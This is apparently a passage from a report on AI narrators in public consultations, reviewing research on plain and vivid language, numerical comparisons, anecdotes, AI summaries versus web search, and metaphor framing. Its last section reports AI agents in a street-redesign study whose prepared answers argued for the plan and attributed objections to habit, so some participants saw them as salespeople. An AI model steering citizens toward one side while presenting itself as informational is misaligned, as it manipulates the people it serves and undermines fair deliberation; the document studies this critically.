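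### Whom a dry document leaves out

Specialist language excludes people partly through its grammar. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, contrasts "how quickly cracks grow in glass" with the academic version, "glass crack growth rate". The latter suits people who know the subject, but it drops the small words that show newcomers how the terms relate. A council report on "kerbside parking displacement impacts" would have the same problem.

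Sharoff also describes iDem, an EU-funded project that develops AI tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying. One of its test sentences gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the AI version, babies born there were expected to live 77 years if they were boys and 81 if they were girls. Most adults would need less help than iDem's readers, but a consultation is supposed to reach those readers too.

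In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people can attend a meeting and still be excluded, because the others take only calm, orderly, general argument seriously. That style comes most easily to people with a long education and conveys some kinds of knowledge badly, so she thought plainer words would not be enough. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women had no accepted argument to make about it. They came to recognise it as a shared wrong by telling each other what had happened to them. A council might likewise learn something from a wheelchair user's account of one trip to the pharmacy that it would not learn from a table of kerb heights.

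Young also denied that the dry style is neutral, since a flat official tone persuades by sounding detached. Aoyama, a developer who helped build a reflection tool for Japanese assemblies, makes a similar point about software. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* quotes Aoyama as writing that any system working through words will shape thought to some degree, "because language is not a neutral vessel". Even the barest sentence about Helsinki's three streets, that they "will be closed to cars", describes the plan from a driver's point of view. A narrator therefore can't avoid influencing people by removing every image.

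This is a good argument against treating dry prose as the safe default, but it doesn't show that all wordings are equally slanted. Young was also defending stories that people tell about their own lives. An AI narrator that invents a wheelchair user isn't passing on anyone's experience. The organisation DemocracyNext (DemNext) gives the example of the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, where members heard from people affected by the abortion laws. DemNext finds it hard to imagine that testimony from an AI model would have had a similar effect.

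### Helping citizens reason or doing it for them

DemocracyNext's paper, published in July 2026, proposes a way to tell helpful AI explanation from harmful, using a test borrowed from David Krakauer, who studies complex systems. Under this test, a tool is complementary if people keep the underlying skill when the tool is gone, as people trained on an abacus keep their arithmetic, and competitive if the skill fades. The paper applies the test to seven "deliberative muscles", or skills that assemblies exercise, one of which is reasoning.

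In its executive summary, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) lists turning dense information packs into podcasts, videos and images as a complementary use of AI, because the packs are usually long and full of text, so people with more time and education are more likely to read them. It lists "pre-digested conclusions" and systems that weigh competing views on citizens' behalf as competitive uses.

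An AI narrator can present evidence and weigh it at the same time. Suppose it turns a 60-page pack of 24,000 words into a 12-minute podcast. At 150 words a minute, the script has room for 1,800 words, or 7.5% of the original. Choosing which evidence to keep is already part of weighing it. DemNext partly allows for this. It wants human experts to develop the evidence and the first drafts, and it describes a first-pass summary as a trade, in which the summary does some of the work that participants could have done and they can then question the result.

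They also admit that they often have to infer how a tool would likely do on Krakauer's test, because researchers have not applied it to many of these tools. Their appeal to "learning styles" is weaker, because psychologists have found little evidence that people learn better from a format that matches their preferred style. The case for a podcast doesn't depend on learning styles, since someone who will never get through 60 pages may still listen for 12 minutes.

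### Why images can help people remember

The usual explanation for the power of images is dual coding, a theory that the psychologist Allan Paivio developed from the late 1960s. It holds that people store words and mental images in two separate but connected systems. "Bench" calls up a word and a picture, while "amenity" calls up little more than the word, so people have two ways to retrieve "bench" later. If each memory trace had a 40% chance of surviving a week, independently of the other, one trace would give a 40% chance of recall and two would give 64%:

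1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

The percentages are invented, but people do recall concrete words better than abstract ones. The more vivid the image they form of a word, the more likely they are to recall it half an hour later, even when they don't expect a test.

Ancient orators used images more deliberately, in a technique called the method of loci. The speaker imagines walking through a familiar building and leaving a striking image in each room, one for each point of the speech. To recall the speech, he imagines the walk again. For *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory* (2017), Martin Dresler and colleagues taught the technique to people with ordinary memories. After six weeks of practice, the participants recalled about 35 more words from a list of 72 than they had before.

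A podcast listener won't get anything like that benefit. Users of the method invent and rehearse their own images, each of which stands for something they need to remember. The listener hears someone else's image once, and it may not stand for anything in particular.

### Comparisons for unfamiliar numbers

Civic documents are full of numbers that few people can judge, such as a £40 million overspend or 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, tested short comparisons that they call perspectives. One of them, reprinted in The Marketing Society's *The power of context*, is that 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States. In three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 participants, perspectives substantially improved people's ability to recall numbers they had read, estimate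 ones they hadn't, and notice altered figures.

The benefit of a vivid comparison can last for weeks. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) tested comparisons such as describing 695,000 square kilometres as about the size of Texas, in experiments with over 1,000 people. Participants still understood the numbers better six weeks later, and many consultations close within six weeks of a briefing.

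Rounding a number also helps. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave readers news stories with either precise or round figures, and those who saw the round figures came closer to the precise values afterwards. iDem's change from 76.8 years to 77 may therefore help readers remember the figure more accurately, even though it makes the text slightly less exact.

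This is the best evidence for vivid explanation, because the comparison restates the fact that people need to remember. But a narrator still has to pick one comparison out of many. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, compared three automatic ways of doing this. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, the three methods produced these comparisons:

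- about 30 cents per person in the United States
- about the cost of a high-end private jet
- about 0.01% of the military budget

Thirty cents makes the cut sound trivial, while a private jet suggests luxury. Cao and colleagues asked people to act as editors and choose the comparisons that would make news articles easier to read. On average, the simple per-person rule did about as well as the method that used the surrounding text. Combining all three methods worked better than using any one of them, because people's preferences differed. But the editors were judging readability, and a very readable comparison can still favour one side. A city of 200,000 people could accurately describe a £6 million library as £30 per resident, 1% of a £600 million budget, or a year's pay for 150 nurses at £40,000 each, though only the last description presents the library as an alternative to paying nurses.

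### The vividness effect

Most vivid details add something to a fact instead of restating it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that such details have unusual power over judgment, and many communicators assume this. Nisbett and Ross also counted emotional interest and closeness to the reader in place or time as part of vividness.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". A later experiment by Taylor and other colleagues suggested why people believe in it anyway. People found vivid messages more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more than the dull ones did.

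More recent evidence supports vividness more strongly. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants. The average effect of vivid messages (Cohen's d) was 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions, both between small and medium. The true averages may be lower, because the analysis left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate an effect. The results also varied widely. In one experiment with 53 passers-by, personal testimonials had an effect of 1.52 on attitudes, while in another, with 142 students, replacing a scientific diagram with a photograph made practically no difference.

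These figures are about persuasion. Two studies suggest that the details people remember best are not always the ones that persuade them. *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, a 1984 experiment, tested people 48 hours after reading about the danger of becoming a problem drinker. Concrete information was memorable and affected their beliefs, but how well they remembered the vivid material did not explain its influence. A dissertation, *The role of imagery in memory for descriptions of behavioral episodes*, found that people recalled more of the concrete information about someone's behaviour but were influenced more by the abstract information about how to judge it.

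Vivid language can sometimes make a message harder to remember. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages as if by accident, so that participants had no particular reason to pay attention. Participants found the vivid versions less persuasive and remembered them less well than the plain ones, apparently because the colourful language and metaphors interfered with the message. Many people listen to podcasts while they cook or drive, so a vivid audio briefing could have the same problem.

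### When a detail carries the point

The effect of a vivid detail seems to depend heavily on what it depicts. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, gave 45 students one of three leaflet-like messages about smoking, alcohol and weight gain. The plain version explained that alcohol slows people's reactions and makes accidents more likely. Another version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", an image that fits the argument. The third described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace", an equally vivid image that brings to mind snails instead of accidents.

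| Version | Arguments recalled, on average |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.2 |
| Vivid, with images that fit the argument | 6.5 |
| Vivid, with images that don't fit | 4.2 |

Students rated the two vivid versions as about equally vivid, but only one helped. In a second experiment, on whether airlines should publicise terrorist threats, people who read a text with off-theme images were worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones than people who read a plain text. In a consultation, that is a more serious problem than forgetting a point or two.

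The evidence on fit is mixed. Blondé and Girandola found that fit did not explain why some vivid messages persuaded people more than others. But they measured agreement, whereas the students were tested on recall. Research on "seductive details", education researchers' term for interesting but irrelevant additions to a text, further supports the role of fit in recall.

In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998), Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had students read about how lightning forms. Some versions included asides, such as one about the danger to golfers. Students who read the asides recalled fewer of the main steps and were worse at using the explanation to solve new problems. The asides did more harm at the beginning of the passage than at the end, probably because they led students to organise the rest of the text around the wrong subject. Opening a briefing with a scene may carry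 the same risk.

Two meta-analyses confirm the pattern. Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope's *Keep It Coherent* (2020) found an overall loss of 0.33 standard deviations across more than 7,000 learners. Günter Daniel Rey (2012) found a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations in recall and nearly 0.5 in applying what people had learned to new problems. Citizens often have to do the latter, for example when someone at a meeting proposes moving the trees to the other side of the road.

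In a description of a plan to plant street trees, thermometer readings of 38°C on bare asphalt and 31°C in the shade convey the main point. A story about a dog that refuses to walk past the building site distracts from it. But a vivid detail helps only the point it illustrates. If the narrator illustrates the benefit of shade with thermometer readings but gives only a number for the lost parking, residents will probably remember more of the case for the trees.

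### One person against a percentage

A story about one person is often the most vivid part of a briefing, and it may misrepresent everyone else. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people an unflattering magazine account of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. They told some readers that her case was typical and others that it was highly unusual. Both groups came away with harsher views of welfare recipients in general, and the warning that she was unusual made hardly any difference.

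Memory adds to the problem. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), by Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, compared statistics about a set of cases with stories about a single case. Over one day, the average effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73%, compared with 32% for a story. Suppose a statistic at first moves a resident's estimate by 10 points and a story moves it by 6. At those rates, the statistic's effect would shrink to 2.7 points by the next day and the story's to about 4.1. A briefing that presents the two side by side could therefore have a balanced effect when people read it but favor the story by the time they reply.

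Traci Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics mainly when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat or their own health. Where less was at stake, statistics had more influence. One patient's story is therefore more likely to outweigh the statistics in a consultation on a hospital closure than one household's story is in a consultation on bin collections. Young's case for testimony still holds, but it requires several people's accounts and some indication of how common each experience is.

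### Reading an AI summary or searching for oneself

All of this evidence comes from texts people wrote or comparisons they designed. Two research groups have measured what people learn from AI text, and their results look contradictory.

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, asked whether people recall more from AI summaries of history than from human ones. In the first study, 193 Americans read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, written either by experts for a university website or by ChatGPT. The second study had 1,907 participants, added a 1968 student protest movement, and used shortened Wikipedia articles as the human texts. In both studies, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly, a roughly medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.48 in each).

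The first study's design favoured the AI because the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the second, they used only questions that participants could answer from any version, and the AI's advantage was just as large. It appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy, which is encouraging for anyone who wants briefings to include more people.

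These results support plain writing more than vivid writing. The AI texts had shorter sentences and better readability scores than the Wikipedia articles, and the researchers did not test analogies or scenes. The AI texts kept their advantage when the researchers told ChatGPT to write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. A slanted summary can therefore teach facts well, and other research has found that AI history summaries can shift opinions. Participants answered right after reading, so the studies didn't measure how much they remembered later.

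There is less evidence on AI pictures and audio. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which adding AI-generated images or summaries to digital stories raised scores on a test after reading, most of all when the summary was an image. Dual coding would predict this. *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension*, an undergraduate project by Johal (2026), found no significant difference in immediate comprehension between a ChatGPT summary, a NotebookLM podcast and a human-written text. A second quiz four hours later had easier questions, so it can't show which format people remembered best.

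Shiri Melumad of the Wharton School and Jin Ho Yun found less favourable results in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In most of them, people learned about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that the AI users felt they had learned less and wrote advice that was shorter, more generic and less factual. Other people, who didn't know which tool each writer had used, found the AI users' advice less helpful.

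To test whether the web searchers had simply found more information, researchers showed 1,979 people the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary (*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, Hedrih, 2026). The difference remained, as it did when everyone used Google and only some people saw its AI Overview. Adding web links to an AI summary didn't help either, because people who already had a summary felt little need to open the sources.

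The two sets of studies compare different things:

| | Karell and colleagues | Melumad and Yun |
|---|---|---|
| AI condition | A finished AI summary | An AI summary |
| Comparison | A finished human summary | Web links that people had to read and combine |
| Test | Factual questions | Advice in people's own words |
| Better result | AI summary | Web links |

The two sets of findings don't really conflict. Nobody in the history studies had to gather or combine information, so those studies measured which finished text was easier to learn from. Melumad and Yun measured what people lose when they don't combine information themselves, and they would probably have found a similar loss with a good human-written digest. The tasks also differed, since answering a question about a fact is easier than deciding which facts a friend needs. Part of the loss may be because the AI users spent less time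 learning. Melumad and Yun's participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and citizens with a stake in the outcome might make more effort.

Outside experiments, people don't have to choose between chatbots and ordinary search. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found from browsing data that people who took up AI chatbots visited a wider range of websites and increasingly used chatbots and search together. The data don't measure how much they learned from those sites, and people who try new tools may be unusually curious.

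An AI briefing should be judged against what its readers would otherwise do. Few residents would spend an evening searching the web about a bus lane, so a clear AI summary probably helps those who would have skimmed a leaflet or read nothing. Members of a citizens' assembly, however, have days to question witnesses and compare their answers, the kind of work that Melumad and Yun's AI users skipped. If members rely on an AI narrator's summary instead, they may do well on a quiz about the evidence but have less of their own to say in the discussion.

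## How far analogies and metaphors change opinions

An analogy that helps people understand a proposal can also suggest what they should do about it. Researchers have measured how much these suggestions change opinions, mostly using short texts written by people. A single metaphor usually sways only a few readers in every hundred, but a comparison that structures a whole message sways more.

### How an analogy carries conclusions across

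Suppose a narrator explaining a plan to store carbon dioxide under the seabed compares the storage site to a bottle of fizzy drink. A resident who follows the comparison goes through roughly three steps.

1. **Matching.** She pairs parts of the familiar case with parts of the new one. The cap corresponds to the layer of rock above the store, because each holds gas down.
2. **Transfer.** She knows much more about bottles than about rock, so she uses the bottle to fill the gaps. Gas rushes out when she loosens a cap, so she expects a crack in the rock to release the carbon dioxide all at once.
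3. **Loss of mismatches.** The carbon dioxide sits in tiny pores in the rock, often a kilometre or more down. A bottle has nothing like this, so the comparison gives her no reason to think about it.

If the narrator compares the store to an old gas field being refilled, a reader will probably infer, without being told, that rock which held gas for millions of years can hold it again. She is then less likely to think about the wells that engineers drilled through that rock.

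A metaphor works in much the same way, with less of the comparison spelled out. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect*, a 2023 paper on metaphor in Mandarin, gives the example of describing the COVID-19 pandemic as a war. The metaphor stresses danger and urgency but leaves out the recovery phase and the need for social distancing.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

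The best-known test of whether people act on such inferences is *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). The researchers first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

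In one study, 485 students read a short report on crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" Addison and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders in 2004 to over 500 in 2007. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement (police, jails, tougher penalties) and reform (tackling causes such as poverty and poor schooling).

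Four online experiments varied the design. The last two columns give the share of people who favoured enforcement. In the final two rows, they instead give the share who chose to look into the police or prisons before making a suggestion.

| People | Where the metaphor appeared | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | Opening sentence and a later verb | 74% | 56% |
| 253 | One word in the opening sentence | 71% | 54% |
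| 235 | Nowhere; people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand | 64% | 65% |
| 178 | One word in the opening sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 172 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Thinking about a beast had no effect unless the report described crime as one. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the report, even though people had only just read it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that an early metaphor changes how people understand what follows, such as a later sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems". The fourth experiment suggests that a metaphor can influence which evidence people ask for next, which is worrying for consultations.

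When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% to 15% of participants chose the metaphor. In the first two experiments, people generally chose the crime figures, which were the same in both versions. Where the one-word metaphor had an effect, it made more difference than party. Republicans were only about 8 percentage points more likely than other participants to favour enforcement.

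In a follow-up study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) gave people a list of policies to choose from. The metaphor still affected their choices, so it did more than bring one kind of answer to mind first.

### Failed replications and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out limitations of these designs. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had not compared the two metaphors with a neutral description of crime in the same experiment, so it was unclear which metaphor was changing opinions. They also had not asked participants for their opinions before showing them the report. The report itself contained other phrases, such as "regain its strength", that could have supported either metaphor.

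Steen and colleagues found no significant effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They added a version that called crime "a problem" and versions without the phrases supporting the metaphor. Participants ranked five policies, and their top two choices gave a score from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 when crime was described as a beast, 1.09 when it was described as a virus and 1.10 when it was described as a problem.

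Two of the experiments by Steen and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading. The average score for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one, whichever word people had read. Reading about rising crime apparently made people want more enforcement, and the researchers detected no additional effect from the choice of metaphor.

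Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, which focused on the policy of neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, one of the five. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 on average in an earlier survey but 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, and combined data from the largest replication with a new experiment on 526 people. In the combined data, 34.0% of those who read about crime as a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read about it as a virus.

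This reanalysis is not very convincing by itself, because its result depends on how one ambiguous policy is classified. Under the old coding, the same combined data suggested the opposite, that the virus metaphor increased support for enforcement. A second new experiment is better evidence because it left that policy out. When 521 people chose between more street patrols and education reform, 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group chose patrols. The difference was only just statistically significant and about a third of the gap between Republicans (70.7%) and Democrats (48.8%).

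The effect seems to survive, but it is much smaller. Converted to Cohen's d, the gap between the two metaphors fell from about 0.36 in the first experiment of 2011 to about 0.18 in the last one of 2015. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) was largely inconclusive. Its 115 participants showed the expected difference only when the researchers excluded the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally and used a lenient, one-directional test. Saying that crime is "like" a beast rather than that it "is" one made no overall difference, so turning a metaphor into an explicit comparison may not weaken its effect.

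The 2015 paper also reports that people who couldn't remember the metaphor a few moments later were affected about as much as those who could, so a council can't find out whether a comparison swayed residents by asking them. People rated "problem", the control word, as describing less severe crime than either metaphor, so it may not have been neutral. An editor who replaces a metaphor with a plain word may therefore change how serious the issue sounds.

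### What many experiments show together

Two meta-analyses compare metaphors with literal wording across many topics. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found an average correlation of r = 0.07 between reading a metaphor and agreeing with the message. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in opinion that the wording accounts for:

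0.07² = 0.0049, or about half of one percent

The same correlation equals a Cohen's d of about 0.14. If half the people who read a literal briefing supported a plan, and opinions followed a bell curve, about 56% of those who read a metaphorical one would support it.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies covering 34,783 participants. It distinguished metaphorical words, such as "under fire" to describe the euro, from metaphorical ideas that organise a whole message. For example, a news story can treat an election as a race by reporting only who is ahead and who is catching up, without using any racing words.

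| Metaphor compared with literal wording | Cohen's d | Support, if the literal version gets 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average, Sopory and Dillard | 0.14 | 56% |
| Best conditions, Sopory and Dillard | 0.93 | 82% |
| Average, Brugman and colleagues | 0.11 | 54% |
| Organising ideas, Brugman and colleagues | 0.22 | 59% |
| Words, Brugman and colleagues | 0.04 | 52% |

These averages are well below the medium effect on attitudes that Amsalem and Zoizner found for political framing in general, and they may still be slightly too high. Journal studies had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations and other outlets. This could mean that weaker results were harder to publish, but the difference might be due to chance.

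The larger figure for organising ideas should be read with care, because a story about who is winning contains different facts from a story about what the candidates propose. Part of its effect probably comes from which facts it emphasises, and would remain even if nobody thought of a race. This distinction hardly matters for a narrator, since a podcast that treats a planning dispute as a contest between two camps will also select facts that fit the contest.

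All these figures compare a metaphor with literal wording. Two metaphors that push opinion in opposite directions should produce a larger difference, perhaps twice as large. Doubling the overall average from Brugman and colleagues gives 0.22, close to the 0.18 difference between the beast and virus metaphors in 2015, but doubling their figure for words gives only 0.08. The crime metaphors may therefore be stronger than most.

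Metaphors changed beliefs (effect size 0.29) more than attitudes (0.10), and had no significant effect on what people intended to do. A resident who reads that traffic is "strangling" her town may conclude that congestion is worse than she thought but still oppose a bypass.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used material closer to a real briefing. They gave people packets of seven or eight pages, based on published articles about AI. One version used human-like language, such as saying that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The study measured 13 opinions, on topics from job losses to who is responsible when AI causes harm. For 12 of them, the evidence suggested that the wording made little or no difference, and for one it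 was unclear.

Another 97 people read articles that warned openly of catastrophe. They came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing. For the first change, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. Readers therefore responded much more to what the articles argued than to human-like wording. But Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test, so the experiment can't show how wording affects people who skim.

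### What makes a metaphor stronger or weaker

The large correlation in Sopory and Dillard's analysis, r = 0.42, applies when a single metaphor is novel, comes early, isn't extended through the text and describes a subject people already know. Only some experiments meet all these conditions, so the figure is less secure than the overall average. Still, the crime experiments fit both the advantage of an early metaphor and the explanation Sopory and Dillard found most convincing, that a metaphor helps people organise the arguments. They found no sign that a metaphor makes the speaker seem more competent or of better character.

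Novel metaphors seem to persuade partly by improving readers' opinion of the text. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) used an opinion piece in favour of United Nations intervention in a conflict between two invented countries. Depending on the version, a region was "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" in it (a novel one) or "involved" in it (literal wording). In the first of three experiments, with 331 people, readers of the novel metaphors rated the text higher on qualities such as clarity and accuracy than readers of the literal version did. People who rated the text higher also tended to support the intervention more.

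That pathway did not appear in two experiments with a shorter text, where people found the novel metaphors fresher, enjoyed the text more and in turn viewed the policy more favourably. Such indirect effects are weaker evidence than a plain difference in support, because people who already like a policy may also rate an article in its favour more highly.

The effect of **familiarity** is harder to interpret. Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors persuade better when people know the subject, but Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the text, and most people feel they understand crime. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* reports two 2023 experiments in which loan fraud seemed more severe when described as an enemy rather than an issue, but only to people who had never experienced telecom fraud. The wording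 didn't change support for action against fraud. Perhaps people need to know enough about a subject to follow the comparison, but not so much that they have already made up their minds. Many residents are probably in that position when a consultation opens.

**Prior views** can also change a metaphor's effect, but neither political side seems to be generally more suggestible. In the 2011 crime experiments, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% of answers from Republicans. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, a 2021 experiment, found no overall effect of describing the pandemic as a war, but the description did influence right-wing participants. A war metaphor may appeal more to people who already favour firm measures.

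### Why scholars of political language report stronger effects

*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies, comparing experiments with critical discourse analysis, in which scholars study real texts and their political setting. Discourse analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, while experimenters found weaker, more mixed effects.

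The difference may come partly from the metaphors studied. Discourse analysts tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors from real politics, whereas experimenters often invent a mild text about an unfamiliar place. The methods also differ. After Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, sentences for drug crimes became longer, and the American incarceration rate has more than quadrupled since. The metaphor fits the policy, but politicians who already wanted longer sentences would have had good reason to use it.

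Experiments can't measure what happens when a whole country hears the same metaphor for years, but data from real campaigns don't suggest that experiments are missing a large effect. *The impact of metaphorical language on social media engagement* (2026) found that more frequent metaphors in political posts raised engagement by 1–2%, and more original ones raised likes and reposts by 6–7%. Those figures show that people noticed and shared the posts, but not that they agreed with them.

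### When people reject a metaphor

Some metaphors make people less willing to accept the conclusion they are meant to support. Ervas (2026), in *Metaphors and Linguistic Intimacy in Ad Populum Arguments*, tested arguments that defend a claim on the grounds that many people accept it. Participants were less likely to judge the conclusion logically acceptable when the argument contained novel and negative metaphors. Conventional and positive metaphors made them feel closer to the group in question, and they agreed more easily.

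This seems to conflict with the evidence that novelty helps, but Ervas asked people to judge an argument's logic, which may have made them examine its wording more closely than they would in a news article. If so, careful readers of a briefing might object to an unusual, hostile comparison, while a comfortable, familiar one could go unexamined.

A metaphor can also backfire because people accept it. In *The War on Prevention* (2015), the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to take some preventive steps. Fighting an enemy means attacking it, which doesn't obviously include restraint, such as drinking less alcohol. Ahrens and colleagues cite further research that links war metaphors for illness to fatalism and to depression in patients. They also cite cases where people openly objected to these metaphors. A council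 that declares "war on waste" might similarly win support for fines but make people less interested in buying fewer things.

### Metaphors written by AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether metaphors written by AI change people's opinions of a public proposal. The closest studies measured understanding and consumer choice. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), GPT-4 wrote three analogies for each of four science concepts and chose the best one. Students in a classroom received textbook explanations with or without the chosen analogies, then took a test on the concepts. Baek (2025) examined whether figurative language in AI travel recommendations affected consumers' choices.

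In 2023, Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog tested how metaphors affect people's understanding of environmental concepts in an experiment with 510 people in Britain (*The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts*). They took ideas for the metaphors from ChatGPT but wrote the texts themselves. Some of the metaphors had small effects on measures related to comprehension. The experiment did not test support for any policy.

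The results for human writing are therefore only a rough guide to AI narrators. An occasional stock metaphor in an AI narrator's summary would probably change few opinions, but a single comparison that runs through a 12-minute podcast would be more like the organising ideas that Brugman and colleagues studied, which had about five times the effect of metaphorical words.

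## What citizens recalled and argued after a narrated briefing

*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) comes close to showing how a narrated briefing affects a consultation. In the experiment, 200 people received a briefing on a plan to redesign a street and were asked what they remembered. They then discussed the plan with two AI agents, voted on it and wrote to the city. The participants were online volunteers playing citizens of an invented city, so this is evidence about AI speech and conversation, not about a real consultation.

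### Two briefings on the same street

The plan borrowed from a real project for the Avenue d'Echallens in Lausanne, Switzerland. It would add bike lanes, benches, greenery and bike racks, remove parking spaces and slow cars to 30 kilometres per hour. Hausladen and colleagues built it into a digital model of another part of Lausanne, made from a drone scan, and named the place Ville d'Ordinaire. They recruited nobody from Switzerland, and nearly two-thirds of the participants lived in the United Kingdom.

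Each person received one of two briefings at random. Both covered the same six topics: residents' involvement, traffic, parking, tree canopy, biodiversity, and "sponge" paving that lets rain soak into the ground.

- **Web page (101 people):** written text with still images of the street before and after the redesign, much like the material many councils publish.
- **Video (99 people):** a 360-degree walk along the street at eye level, with a narrator and sounds that seemed to come from particular places. The narrator tied facts to things in view, a technique borrowed from the method of loci.

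The narrator's script is full of vivid details. In the section on residents, the narrator mentions 35 local businesses and points out "the crêpe shop owner just over there". In the section on traffic, listeners hear a rush of engines and then a different sound once the redesign is in place. In the section on paving, the narrator explains that a layer of gravel and soil can hold up to 2,000 litres of water per 100 square metres, "roughly ten bathtubs full of water".

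The voice came from Chirp 3 HD, a Google text-to-speech system. The paper doesn't state who wrote the script, so a person may have written what the system read aloud. The paper describes the two briefings as identical in content but doesn't reproduce the web page's wording, so it's unclear whether the page also mentioned bathtubs.

### Two AI agents with the project's talking points

After the briefing, participants wrote down everything they could remember. They then talked to Flo, an AI agent that answered factual questions, and afterward to Gustavo, an agent that raised trade-offs and encouraged them to consider other people's points of view. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. They used the same pack of facts, which the researchers had drawn from Lausanne's planning documents, and the same prepared answers to likely questions.

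The prepared answers acknowledged concerns but then argued for the redesign, sometimes attributing objections to habit or opposition rather than evidence. Some participants saw the AI as a "salesperson" for the project, while others found both agents neutral. An earlier version of the paper, which analysed 195 of the participants, reported that 53% had high trust in the information. It also found that the agents went beyond the fact pack in only one conversation, and that what they added was correct. An AI narrator can therefore stick to its facts and still argue for one side. In this case, the bias came from instructions that people had written.

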